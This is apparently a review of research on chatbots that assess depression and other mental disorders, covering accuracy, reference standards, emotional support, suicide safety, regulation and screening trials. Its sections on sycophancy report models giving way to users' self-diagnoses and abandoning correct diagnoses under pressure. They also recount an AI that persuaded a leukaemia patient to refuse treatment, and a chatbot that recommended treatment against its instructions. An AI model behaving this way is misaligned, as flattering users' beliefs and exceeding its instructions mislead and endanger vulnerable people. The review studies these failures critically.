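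The researchers report that 90% of the predictions either agreed with the questionnaire or were backed by clinicians when they disagreed with it. This counts every agreement as a success, although the questionnaire and the model can both be wrong. The comparable figure for the questionnaire would be the share of agreements plus the share of disagreements that clinicians settled in its favour, but the summary of the study gives neither share. The result therefore can't support the headline "AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression" (UT Austin News, 2024).

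### An interview in two stages

Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, tested a chatbot that chooses its own questions. The chatbot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, began with open questions and formed a hypothesis about the person's disorder. It then went through the DSM-5 criteria for that disorder one at a time, asking follow-up questions when an answer was unclear. Finally, in a step hidden from participants, it estimated how likely each of nine disorders was, and the researchers counted an estimate of 50% or more as a diagnosis.

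The 303 participants came from an online research platform. Of these, 248 had said that a clinician had diagnosed them with at least one of the nine disorders, and 55 were healthy controls. They had completed a standard questionnaire for each disorder in an earlier study. The reference standard was the diagnosis that participants reported.

For depression, the paper gives a kappa of 0.54 for the interview and 0.50 for the PHQ-9. These figures are doubtful because, for seven of the nine disorders, the interview's published kappa is within 0.01 of its published sensitivity, and the two measures would rarely be that close. The table below gives the published sensitivity and specificity, and kappas recalculated from them and from the number of people who reported each diagnosis.

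| Disorder (people reporting it) | Interview: sensitivity, specificity | Questionnaire: sensitivity, specificity | Recalculated kappa: interview | Recalculated kappa: questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (193) | 0.74, 0.45 | 0.66, 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Generalised anxiety (186) | 0.63, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Post-traumatic stress (98) | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
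| Bipolar disorder (45) | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (32) | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.57, 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Autism (31) | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On these figures, the interview was a little better than the PHQ-9 for depression, but both did poorly. The interview wrongly flagged more than half of the people who had not reported a depression diagnosis. It performed close to chance for anxiety, but did much better than the questionnaires for obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder.

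The results text and the table are also inconsistent about statistical significance. According to the text, only the difference for eating disorders was significant, and it lost significance after correction for testing nine disorders. The table gives p = 0.16 for eating disorders, but p = 0.04 for depression, 0.002 for bipolar disorder, and values that round to zero for obsessive-compulsive disorder and autism. If the table is right, the last three differences remain significant after the correction, but the one for depression does not.

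There are reasons to doubt even the large gains. An established autism questionnaire that does no better than chance suggests a problem with the data or the calculation, not only with the questionnaire. The interview may also have had an unfair advantage, because Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that a few participants may have told the chatbot their diagnosis. Someone who has known for years that they are autistic might well mention it when a chatbot asks an open question about their mental health, but a tick-box form gives them nowhere to write it.

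The reported diagnosis is also a poor guide to a person's current symptoms. Participants had confirmed that their diagnosis was ongoing, but treatment may have relieved them. A woman who feels well on an antidepressant could truthfully report a diagnosis of depression and score 4 on the PHQ-9, and the study would count the questionnaire as wrong. Having a clinician interview everyone at about the same time as the chatbot, as Sikström and colleagues recommend, could avoid this.

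They also argue that the interview separates disorders better. Depression and anxiety scores were much more strongly correlated on the questionnaires (0.79) than in the interview (0.23). The correlation between the reported diagnoses was 0.44, so the questionnaires do seem to confuse the two disorders, but the interview may have missed people who had both.

The chatbot's design could explain that. It settled on one hypothesis and spent the rest of the interview checking it, so it could easily leave a second disorder unexplored. Sikström and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the weak results for depression and anxiety. Clinicians in Zimmerman and Mattia's study probably missed second disorders in the same way.

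The interview also did not separate depression from bipolar disorder well. Its likelihood ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for the questionnaires and 0.05 for the reported diagnoses. Since past mania rules out major depressive disorder, a careful interviewer should rarely rate both as likely.

### Free interviewing

PsyCIDRA, the system Mohammadi and colleagues built to interview their simulated patients, has the most freedom, with no set list or order of questions. One agent conducts the interview and keeps private notes on the evidence so far, the topics covered, what remains unclear and a few useful questions to ask next. It can look up ICD-11 criteria and 60 short guides that experts wrote for particular situations. For example, the guide for a guarded patient recommends asking shorter questions and respecting refusals. A second agent reads the finished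 transcript, lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and notes what is missing. This agent can also decline to suggest a diagnosis.

The researchers compared PsyCIDRA with the same language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, given the same task without the notes, guides, reference material or detailed reasoning instructions. They did not include a questionnaire in the comparison, so the results don't show whether either chatbot outperforms the PHQ-9.

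PsyCIDRA's first diagnosis was correct for 49 of 81 simulated patients, compared with 42 for the plain model. A test on 53 other simulated patients indicates that the gain came mainly from the interviewing. Replacing the plain model's interviewer alone with PsyCIDRA's interviewing agents raised the number of correct first diagnoses from 39 to 44, while replacing only the diagnostic step raised it to 40. With a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the diagnostic agent made more difference than the interviewer. The researchers used these 53 cases while developing the system, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

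The researchers randomly assigned adult volunteers in Iran to PsyCIDRA or the plain model and analysed 101 interviews. Two psychologists read each transcript, without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's decision matched theirs in 39 of 49 cases (79.6%), and the plain model's in 34 of 52 (65.4%). A gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two were equally accurate.

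The researchers also ran both diagnostic agents on all 101 transcripts, which is a cleaner comparison because both had the same evidence. The psychologists thought that 58 of the transcripts did not support any diagnosis. The plain model suggested a disorder in 31 of these, and PsyCIDRA's diagnostic agent did so in 19. In the other 43, PsyCIDRA's agent ranked the psychologists' main diagnosis first in 29 and the plain model in 26. Most of the improvement therefore came from suggesting fewer disorders when the evidence was thin, which is useful in a tool that volunteers without a disorder may use.

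Agreement with the psychologists is still a limited measure, because they saw only what the chatbot had drawn out. Suppose the exhausted woman from the earlier examples talks to PsyCIDRA, which never asks about the week when she hardly slept and felt wonderful. The psychologists and the diagnostic agent both read about her exhaustion and low mood and decide on depression, so the agent's answer counts as correct. Mohammadi and colleagues point out this weakness. Only a separate interview by a clinician could reveal what the chatbot had missed.

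### Models that read a finished interview

Many of the accuracy figures quoted for AI in psychiatry come from models that read text and never ask a question. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, on three filmed interviews in which an actor played a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. The models read transcripts and the clinicians watched the films. Both groups rated 100 possible symptoms and signs as present, absent or impossible to assess, and three experts agreed on the correct ratings.

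The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right 72% of the time and the clinicians 68%. GPT-5.1's lead was not statistically significant for any of the three patients after correction for multiple tests. Clinicians tended to err by rating symptoms as present or absent when the interview had not settled the matter. GPT-5.1 was more inclined to err by calling a symptom impossible to assess, especially when judging it required seeing or hearing the patient, as with restlessness or a flat emotional tone. It got none of the nine such items right for the patient with schizophrenia. A diagnostic chatbot that communicates only by text couldn't see or hear the patient either, and it would also have to choose the questions.

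Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, used a better reference standard, the SCID. They gave five language models the transcripts of interviews with 555 people about recent stressful experiences. The interviewers had asked about emotions, coping and support from others, but not directly about symptoms. The best model classified 86% of people correctly for depression. Only 81 of the 555 had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. For anxiety disorders, the best model was right 72% of the time, slightly less often than the same program would have been.

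Zhu and colleagues examined the short explanations that one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, wrote before each answer. When the model missed people with anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, its explanations often included their symptoms, but also signs that they were coping, had support or were still functioning. The model seemed to give these strengths more weight than the symptoms. Functioning matters for a diagnosis, but a person with supportive friends can still have a disorder. A free conversation brings out such details far more readily than a symptom list, so a chatbot needs rules for weighing them.

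Other studies use DAIC-WOZ, the collection of interviews on which Hu and colleagues tested AgentMental. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained one model only on what the participants said and another only on what the virtual interviewer, Ellie, said. The model trained on Ellie's words did better, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.85.

Ellie asked people whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. If they had, Ellie asked how long ago, whether they still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. The model had learned to rely on these follow-up questions, so it was detecting people who had already told Ellie about their mental health history. Sikström's chatbot may have done much the same with participants who named their diagnosis. Detecting these people is of little use for screening, because people with undiagnosed depression won't have a diagnosis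 to mention.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same shortcut in two other collections. In an Italian one, a model that read only the interviewer's questions reached an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the same kind of model reading only the answers. On the DAIC-WOZ interviews used to tune models, one type of model had scored 0.88 on Ellie's questions and 0.85 on the answers. On interviews held back for a final check, it scored 0.62 and 0.59. Results on tuning data can therefore be far too optimistic.

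The DAIC-WOZ labels are PHQ-8 scores, which *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes as screening results rather than clinical diagnoses. The paper treats the dataset as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence that a system is ready for clinics.

A recent review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026), mixes such results with those of chatbots that conduct assessments. It includes 18 studies from four databases. For depression and anxiety, it reports that language models correctly identified 84% to 93% of people with the disorder and 80% to 96% of those without it. It concludes that chatbots perform well enough to be clinically relevant.

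Their own list of studies gives less reason for confidence. The chart of sensitivities draws on five studies, only one of them about depression. In that study, models read people's diaries and the researchers used the PHQ-9 as the standard. The other four concerned cognitive impairment, schizophrenia or post-traumatic stress after childbirth. The correlation of 0.96 with experts on suicide risk comes from hypothetical scenarios. One study in the list used GPT-4 to analyse interviews about a urological condition. None of the studies compared a chatbot's own interview about depression with a clinician's independent diagnosis. Morales Gil and colleagues do warn about a moderate risk of bias and about how much the studies differ.

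### What counted as the correct answer

The table lists the reference standard behind each result and whether the researchers measured a questionnaire against the same standard.

| Study | What the system did | Reference standard | Questionnaire measured against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitsky and colleagues | Asked the PHQ-9, with numbers as answers | None | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Asked the PHQ-9, with free answers | The same person's score on the form | No, the form was the standard |
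| Jin and colleagues | Asked fixed questions, with free answers | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | Yes |
| Weisenburger and colleagues | Predicted a form's score from a spoken interview | The form, with clinicians judging the larger differences | No, the form was most of the standard |
| Sikström and colleagues | Interviewed in two stages | Clinician's diagnosis, as reported by the participant | Yes |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, simulated patients | Interviewed freely | Diagnosis in the original health record | No |
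| Mohammadi and colleagues, volunteers | Interviewed freely | Two psychologists' reading of the chatbot's transcript | No |
| Lenz and colleagues | Read three acted interviews | Panel of three experts | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Read 555 interviews | SCID | No |
| Burdisso and colleagues | Read DAIC-WOZ interviews | PHQ-8 score | No, the form was the standard |
| Watawana and colleagues | Read three collections of interviews | PHQ-8 score for two, clinicians' DSM-5 diagnosis for the Italian one | No |

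Only two studies, Jin's and Sikström's, compared a conversation and a questionnaire against the same separate standard. Both found the conversation more accurate for depression. But in Jin's study the PHQ-9 performed unusually poorly and the chatbot asked different questions, while in Sikström's the advantage was small and the standard was doubtful. Conversations may well be more accurate, but the evidence so far is too weak to establish this.

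### Whether emotional support made the difference

None of these researchers compared a supportive chatbot with an otherwise identical one that offered no support. Jin's chatbot did better than the PHQ-9 without commenting on people's answers, so support can't explain its better performance. HopeBot offered support, and its scores were on average the same as the form's.

Of Sikström's 303 participants, 57% rated the interview very or extremely empathic and 54% very or extremely supportive. But every participant talked to the same chatbot, and the published analysis does not relate these ratings to accuracy, so they show only that people felt well treated.

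The trial with volunteers in Iran provides weak evidence that a warmer interviewer can be less thorough. The psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's interviewer above the plain model for rapport and conversational flow, but below it for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). The gap is small, and the two interviewers differed in their notes, guides and reference material as well as in their manner. In the 2023 study, the chatbot with empathy instructions also covered fewer symptoms than the one without them.

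## Can emotional support make an assessment worse?

The 2023 study and the PsyCIDRA trial both offer tentative evidence that a warmer chatbot asks less, but the PsyCIDRA result is less certain than the average suggests. In the separate ratings that Mohammadi and colleagues report, only one of the two psychologists found PsyCIDRA's interviewer less thorough than the plain model (3.19 against 3.60 out of 5). The other rated it slightly higher (3.87 against 3.77).

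Even if a supportive chatbot asks every question, its support could distort the answers or what people make of the result.

### Reassurance that closes a topic

Suppose the exhausted woman from the earlier examples says that some mornings she would rather not wake up. To comfort her, a chatbot might reply that many people feel like that when they are overworked. The reply is kind, but it suggests that the thought isn't a symptom, so she has little reason to mention it again. It also implies that the feeling is normal, when it is too early to tell and the interview is meant to find out.

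The evidence that emotional support can make an assessment worse is indirect. One of the 21 chatbot users whom Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed said that empathy can turn into a message like "you're fine just the way you are", which doesn't help someone trying to change. Another complained that a chatbot had responded to his irritation but not to the problem that caused it. Both were describing everyday use, not an assessment. In the PsyCIDRA trial, psychologists rated how well the chatbots showed empathy without false reassurance. The plain model scored 3.34 out of 5 and PsyCIDRA 3.59, while both scored above 4.5 for clear questions. The lower empathy scores could reflect false reassurance or too little empathy.

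To keep emotional support from making the assessment worse, a chatbot can acknowledge the feeling without interpreting it and then ask the next question: "That sounds frightening. How often do you have that thought?" Developers can use simulated patients to test whether it does this.

### Agreement with a self-diagnosis

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user hints at a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes less accurate or less independent as a result. Warmth alone does not meet these conditions, so a chatbot can say "I'm sorry it's been such a hard year" without being sycophantic. An example of sycophancy would be answering "Yes, that sounds like ADHD" when the person has only described being bored at work.

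Warmth seems to make sycophancy more likely. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot replies in about 1,600 real conversations to be warmer, then trained five language models on these conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical exam questions. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to about 12 when the user said they were sad. Models trained on a cold, neutral style did about as well as the originals or better.

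Most diagnostic chatbots get their warmth from written instructions, which may reduce accuracy less than training does. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested two models with such instructions. Errors rose less, and less consistently, than with training, but they still rose by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other when the user stated a wrong belief. All five models in the study are now old, and the test used single questions instead of interviews. The danger is real, but its size in a current diagnostic chatbot is unknown.

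*When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), comes closer to psychiatric assessment. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which an adult wonders whether they have ADHD. Each scenario had two versions with the same first message. The user then either added clinical facts, such as whether the problem went back to childhood, or only became more convinced that they had ADHD. The researchers sent both versions to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and two raters counted the replies that were more certain about the diagnosis than the information justified.

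| Message | What the increasingly convinced user adds | Overconfident replies to this user | Overconfident replies to the user who adds facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet (same message in both versions) | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| 2 | A positive online screening test | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | Recognising themselves in posts about ADHD | 20.1% | 9.0% |
| 4 | Growing certainty | 29.2% | 9.7% |
| 5 | A request to confirm the diagnosis | 38.2% | 11.8% |

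In the second message, a questionnaire score becomes evidence for a diagnosis. According to a figure cited by Qin and colleagues, only 12–22% of positive ADHD screens in primary care are correct.

Some of the effect could come from the wording. By the fifth message, the convinced user had written more and had mentioned ADHD about six times, compared with once in the other version. The raters could also tell which version they were reading. But the rise is steep, and it began before anyone asked for confirmation. The study shows that chatbots yield to a user's conviction, but it does not show that emotional support makes them yield more, because it did not vary warmth.

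Pressure from a patient can also make a chatbot abandon a correct diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases from general medicine. After each model named its most likely diagnosis, a simulated patient objected three times without adding any symptoms. When the patient proposed a wrong disease, the models adopted it in 23.2% of conversations. When the patient only expressed doubt, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average.

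Some of the simulated patients argued for a diagnosis they found easier to accept, as a person ashamed of depression might insist they are "just tired". A chatbot could easily agree to seem understanding.

Newer models were better at resisting patients' wrong suggestions. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, while an older model, Gemma 3, accepted one half the time. But when the patient proposed a wrong disease that resembled the right one, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations, and its accuracy on the exam-based cases fell by 12 points.

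The chatbot may also influence what the person reports. A participant in Cao, Laabadli and colleagues' study described a chatbot that brought up things he hadn't mentioned and seemed to know the reasons for his feelings, which made him feel seen. The chatbot may have guessed right, but someone who takes a plausible guess for deep understanding could come to believe they have a symptom they don't, and the transcript would then record it as their own report. Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os (2026) argue in *The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding* that some people identify so strongly with a psychiatric label that they begin to behave in line with it, so the mistake could last beyond the interview.

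Qin and colleagues found that when users supplied clinical facts, the chatbots generally moved in the direction the facts supported. This suggests that a chatbot should have facts to weigh against the user's conviction if it asks about childhood, work and home before giving any opinion. A developer can also leave the diagnosis to a separate model that reads only the transcript, as PsyCIDRA does, although the transcript still contains the person's own theory. Warning users is probably not enough. In research cited by Manoranjan and colleagues, warnings about sycophancy changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

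### Changing a question that researchers have tested

Developers often soften questionnaire items to make them sound caring. The PHQ-9 asks how often the person has been bothered by "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". A gentler version might ask whether things have felt a bit heavy lately. More people could say yes to that, including people who are merely tired, while someone who feels hopeless might not recognise themselves in it.

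The usual cut-off of 10 applies to the original wording, and even explaining the word "bothered" can shift people's scores. A chatbot can avoid this by asking each item exactly as printed and offering support after the answer. A reworded version needs its own comparison with clinical interviews before anyone applies the old cut-off to it.

### Too much trust and too much private detail

People who feel understood by a chatbot may believe its assessment more than they should. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions linked to AI use, argues that feeling understood and validated may lead people to trust a chatbot, whatever it is validating. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn primary care doctors that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. These are arguments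 by clinicians and researchers, and testing them would require an experiment that varies the emotional support and measures how much people believe the same diagnosis.

Trusting an AI's wrong answer can be fatal. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and he died of his cancer.

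A chatbot's stated confidence offers little protection against a wrong diagnosis. In the test on 81 simulated patients, the plain model gave its first diagnosis with high confidence in 46 cases and was wrong in 15 of them. PsyCIDRA gave only five high-confidence diagnoses, all correct. Mohammadi and colleagues designed the reports in the volunteer trial for experts to check, so they did not show them to participants. Someone who asks a public chatbot for a diagnosis receives it without an expert checking it first.

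Support can also lead people to reveal more private information than they meant to. Almost all participants in a study by Cao, Laabadli and colleagues said that they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had described grief or trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take more care of their data, but a chatbot's empathy is not evidence of that.

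A diagnostic interview is partly meant to encourage the extra openness, but harm can come from sharing details that the assessment doesn't need, or that reach someone the person didn't expect. In the PsyCIDRA trial, a psychologist flagged an irrelevant request for personal data in one interview with each chatbot. A chatbot can limit the risk by explaining who will read the answers before it asks the first question, and by returning to the symptoms when the conversation drifts. Participants in the study by Cao, Laabadli and colleagues also wanted automatic deletion, password protection and outside checks that companies delete what they promise to.

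### When suicidal thoughts come up

A diagnostic chatbot has to ask about suicide, so it must be able to respond when someone reports suicidal thoughts. Most people who report thoughts of death are not in immediate danger. A clinician would normally ask next whether the person intends to act, has a plan and has the means. If the danger is immediate, the chatbot should stop the assessment and direct the person to emergency help, ideally by connecting them to a human. Otherwise it can continue and make sure that a clinician sees the answer. Support matters here because people who have just disclosed suicidal thoughts may regret it if the chatbot gives them only a telephone number.

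When PsyCIDRA's interviewer model judges that there is an urgent risk of suicide, violence or medical harm, it can use a tool to end the interview, display a fixed message that refers the person to help, and flag the session for human review. The plain model had instructions to do the same. Six interviews in the trial ended in a safety stop, three at the participant's request and three on a model's decision. The records show that the referral message appeared but not whether anyone followed up.

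Two psychologists also checked the 101 analysed transcripts for safety problems. At least one of them flagged a concern in 3 of the 49 interviews with PsyCIDRA, the warmer interviewer, and 2 of the 52 with the plain model. Two of PsyCIDRA's three concerns were about neglecting a crisis, and both psychologists agreed on one of those, while none of the plain model's were of that kind. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but missing even one crisis is serious. The check also left out four of the six stopped interviews, which were too short to be among the 101.

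The choice of model also affects when an interview stops. With the same instructions and the same 53 simulated patients, PsyCIDRA's interviewer ended about 4% of interviews when it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and 17% when it ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The patients may have revealed different things in each interview, but the size of the gap suggests that the two models use different thresholds for stopping. A developer could have a separate program check every message for signs of danger, so that the decision to stop doesn't depend only on the model that is meant to keep the person talking.

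### When support becomes therapy

A chatbot that comforts someone for half an hour can easily start offering treatment. In the PsyCIDRA trial, a psychologist flagged one of the plain model's interviews because the model recommended treatment, which its instructions prohibited. Users may also expect treatment, since all 21 participants in Cao, Laabadli and colleagues' study had used chatbots for therapy or companionship.

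*Fatal deception*, a paper on people who mistake chatbots for therapists, explains that a therapist accepts the patient's emotions but challenges distorted beliefs, and that validation without that challenge can strengthen the illness. An interviewer rarely has reason to challenge beliefs, so a chatbot that goes from assessing patients to comforting them may offer validation without the challenge.

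In the United States, the rules depend largely on what a product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these devices as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, among other purposes. A chatbot sold as a test for depression would fit that definition. But according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair explained that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools. Those tools include the general chatbots that Qin and colleagues tested, which people already ask whether they have ADHD.

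The FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health by December 2025, according to the law firm Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA does not regulate most of the AI mental health tools already available.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law reserves therapy for licensed professionals, and its definition of therapy includes diagnosing a person's mental health. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions or mental states. Under that wording, a company could not offer people in Illinois a chatbot that diagnoses depression by itself, however supportive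 or accurate it was.

### What a cold interviewer costs

A cold interviewer also does harm if people leave before it reaches the important questions or keep their answers short, so none of this means that a diagnostic chatbot should be neutral and brisk. Someone who gives up at the question about sleep is never asked about suicide, and gets neither a diagnosis nor a referral. One of Cao, Laabadli and colleagues' participants said that she would be less open about her trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake or robotic.

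Some evidence goes against this reply. In 2023, volunteers found the chatbot without empathy instructions the most engaging of the three ChatGPT versions, and another of Cao, Laabadli and colleagues' participants found it easier to confide in a program because it had no real feelings. People seem to differ, and those who most need warmth may be the least likely to volunteer for a study.

The experiments on sycophancy can't settle whether emotional support makes an assessment worse, because they used written questions or simulated patients, which never lose patience and leave. Studies of real interviews can also miss people who don't finish. Of the 143 people who registered for the PsyCIDRA trial, 30 had neither completed an interview nor reached a safety stop by the time of the analysis, so the psychologists had no transcripts from them to rate. To compare a warm interviewer with a cold one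 fairly, researchers would have to count everyone who began an interview and treat a depressed person who left halfway as a missed case.

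## Do people fare better after a chatbot assesses them?

An assessment does little good unless it leads to useful help. If a chatbot correctly concludes that an exhausted woman is probably depressed, she may still never contact a doctor. If she does, the clinic may offer her the wrong treatment, and even the right treatment may fail. Finishing an assessment, seeking help, receiving suitable care and having fewer symptoms later are therefore separate outcomes.

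### Finishing the assessment

People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's programme for anxiety and depression. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, estimates that about 40% of the programme's services use a chatbot called Limbic Access for these referrals. The chatbot asks for contact details and checks that the person is eligible. If the person agrees, it then gives the PHQ-9, a similar questionnaire on anxiety, and some further questions, and passes the answers to the clinician who will carry out the assessment.

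*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 21,546 referrals made through the chatbot, 97% of people completed the optional clinical questions. This figure leaves out anyone who gave up before submitting a referral, and NICE still wants data on how many people do.

Completion looks lower when researchers count everyone who was offered the chatbot. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, 222 of 329 Americans agreed to use one. According to Morales Gil and colleagues, 168 of them completed its PHQ-9, about half of everyone offered the chatbot. Distressed people were more likely to agree, but so were people who already had a diagnosis or were in treatment.

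Neither study gave a comparable group an ordinary form, so neither can show that more people finish an assessment when it is a conversation. The evidence on preference is a little better. People often rate AI interviews well, and 82% of the 433 people who answered NICE's questionnaire for users of Talking Therapies were willing to use digital technology before an assessment. Others found it hard to talk about their symptoms that way and preferred a person. These preferences are a good reason to offer a chatbot as one option, but they don't show whether anyone's health improves.

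### Whether screening helps

Doctors disagree about whether even an ordinary depression questionnaire improves patients' health. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends screening all adults for depression but found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. Its depression recommendation, in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), relies partly on 17 trials with 18,437 participants. After about six months, the groups that received the screening programmes had 40% lower odds of still having depression or marked symptoms, but average symptom scores did not differ significantly between groups.

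Most of these programmes combined screening with other support, such as extra help with managing care. Only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened control group. In the other 13, everyone filled in a questionnaire, but only the intervention group's clinicians saw the results. The trials therefore give reasonable support for screening combined with better care, but provide much less evidence about screening alone.

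Thombs, Ziegelstein and colleagues (2014) had already made this objection to an earlier version of the guideline, in a review whose title begins *There are no randomized controlled trials that support*. They argued that a fair trial of screening must meet three conditions:

- Researchers assign people to the groups before any screening takes place.
- They exclude people whose depression a doctor has already diagnosed or is treating, because screening can't discover those cases.
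- Both groups can get the same treatment. Otherwise an extra nurse or therapist could explain the benefit.

By that standard, they found no trial in which screening had helped. The task force's evidence has grown since, but few trials compare screened and unscreened people. *Screening for depression among the general adult population*, which informed Canadian guidance, included only three such trials, which were too different to combine. In one Canadian trial, family doctors received their patients' PHQ-9 scores before the appointment, except in the control group. Silverstone, Rittenbach and colleagues (2017) report in *Depression Outcomes in Adults Attending Family Practice Were Not Improved by Screening* that neither screening nor the added treatments (stepped care and online therapy) improved depression over 12 weeks.

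Among people not already diagnosed, an even smaller share of positive screens is correct than in the earlier example of 1,000 people. In *Does depression screening in primary care improve mental health outcomes?*, Thombs, Markham and colleagues (2021) considered a practice where 5% of patients have undiagnosed depression. Only about four in 18 positive PHQ-9 results there would be correct.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The task force says that people who screen positive need further evaluation and access to treatment. A chatbot inside a clinic might lead to both, but one on a public website that gives a result and suggests seeing a doctor is much closer to the screening that Thombs and colleagues doubt.

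### Telling people their result

A German trial called DISCOVER tested almost exactly what such a website does. Kohlmann and colleagues report the main results in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening*. Of 5,457 people who joined online, 4,878 completed the PHQ-9. The trial then randomly assigned 1,178 people who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis of depression to one of three groups. The first group was not told their results. The second was told that they had significant depressive symptoms and should seek a professional's opinion, and received general information about treatment and a link for making an appointment. The third received the same advice adapted to their symptoms, beliefs about the causes, preferred treatment and where they lived.

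| | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 391 | 393 | 394 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score after 6 months | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| More frequent thoughts of death or self-harm after 1 month | 6.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| More frequent thoughts of death or self-harm after 6 months | 9.4% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

The feedback made no significant difference to symptoms, or to how many people sought help or started therapy or antidepressants. The trial was large, and a rough calculation from its published confidence intervals suggests that tailored feedback is unlikely to have improved the average score by more than about one point out of 27.

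Of the people offered feedback, 95% opened it, so unread messages don't explain the result. Cost is also an unlikely explanation, because German health insurance covers treatment for depression. The result held after adjustment for whether people met the DSM-5 criteria in a SCID interview, so false positives don't explain it either.

Everyone improved by more than three points, including the people who received no feedback. People tend to join such a study when they feel worse than usual, and many then recover somewhat. In a chatbot study that measured people before and after without a control group, this improvement could easily have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

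*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after one month, thoughts of death had become more frequent for 37 of 300 people who received standard feedback and 20 of 312 who received none (p = 0.01). This difference may be due to chance, because the team made 16 comparisons between feedback and no feedback. If feedback had no effect, 16 independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 15% of the time. The difference had also largely disappeared after six months. Still, the outcome is too serious to assume that giving people a result is harmless. Fewer than 5% of each group reported that a professional had diagnosed depression or burnout when the SCID had found no depression, and feedback did not significantly change this, despite fears that it would lead to many wrong diagnoses.

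DISCOVER used a form and written feedback, and a conversation might be more persuasive. The organisers also advertised it as a study of stress and well-being, so most participants were not looking for a depression test, and people who seek one out may be more ready to act. Still, the tailored feedback named each person's symptoms and responded to their worries, as a good chatbot would, and it did no better than the standard feedback. Sikorski and colleagues also cite an earlier trial by Batterham and colleagues in which online feedback did not increase the use of care.

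### More people asking for help

Limbic Access may help at an earlier point, by making it easier to ask for treatment. Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Nature Medicine*, using records of about 129,400 people referred to 28 Talking Therapies services. Fourteen services had introduced the chatbot, and 14 similar ones used an online form. The study compared the three months before the launch with the three months after it. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives these results:

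| | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals before | 30,690 | 30,425 |
| Referrals after | 36,070 | 32,240 |
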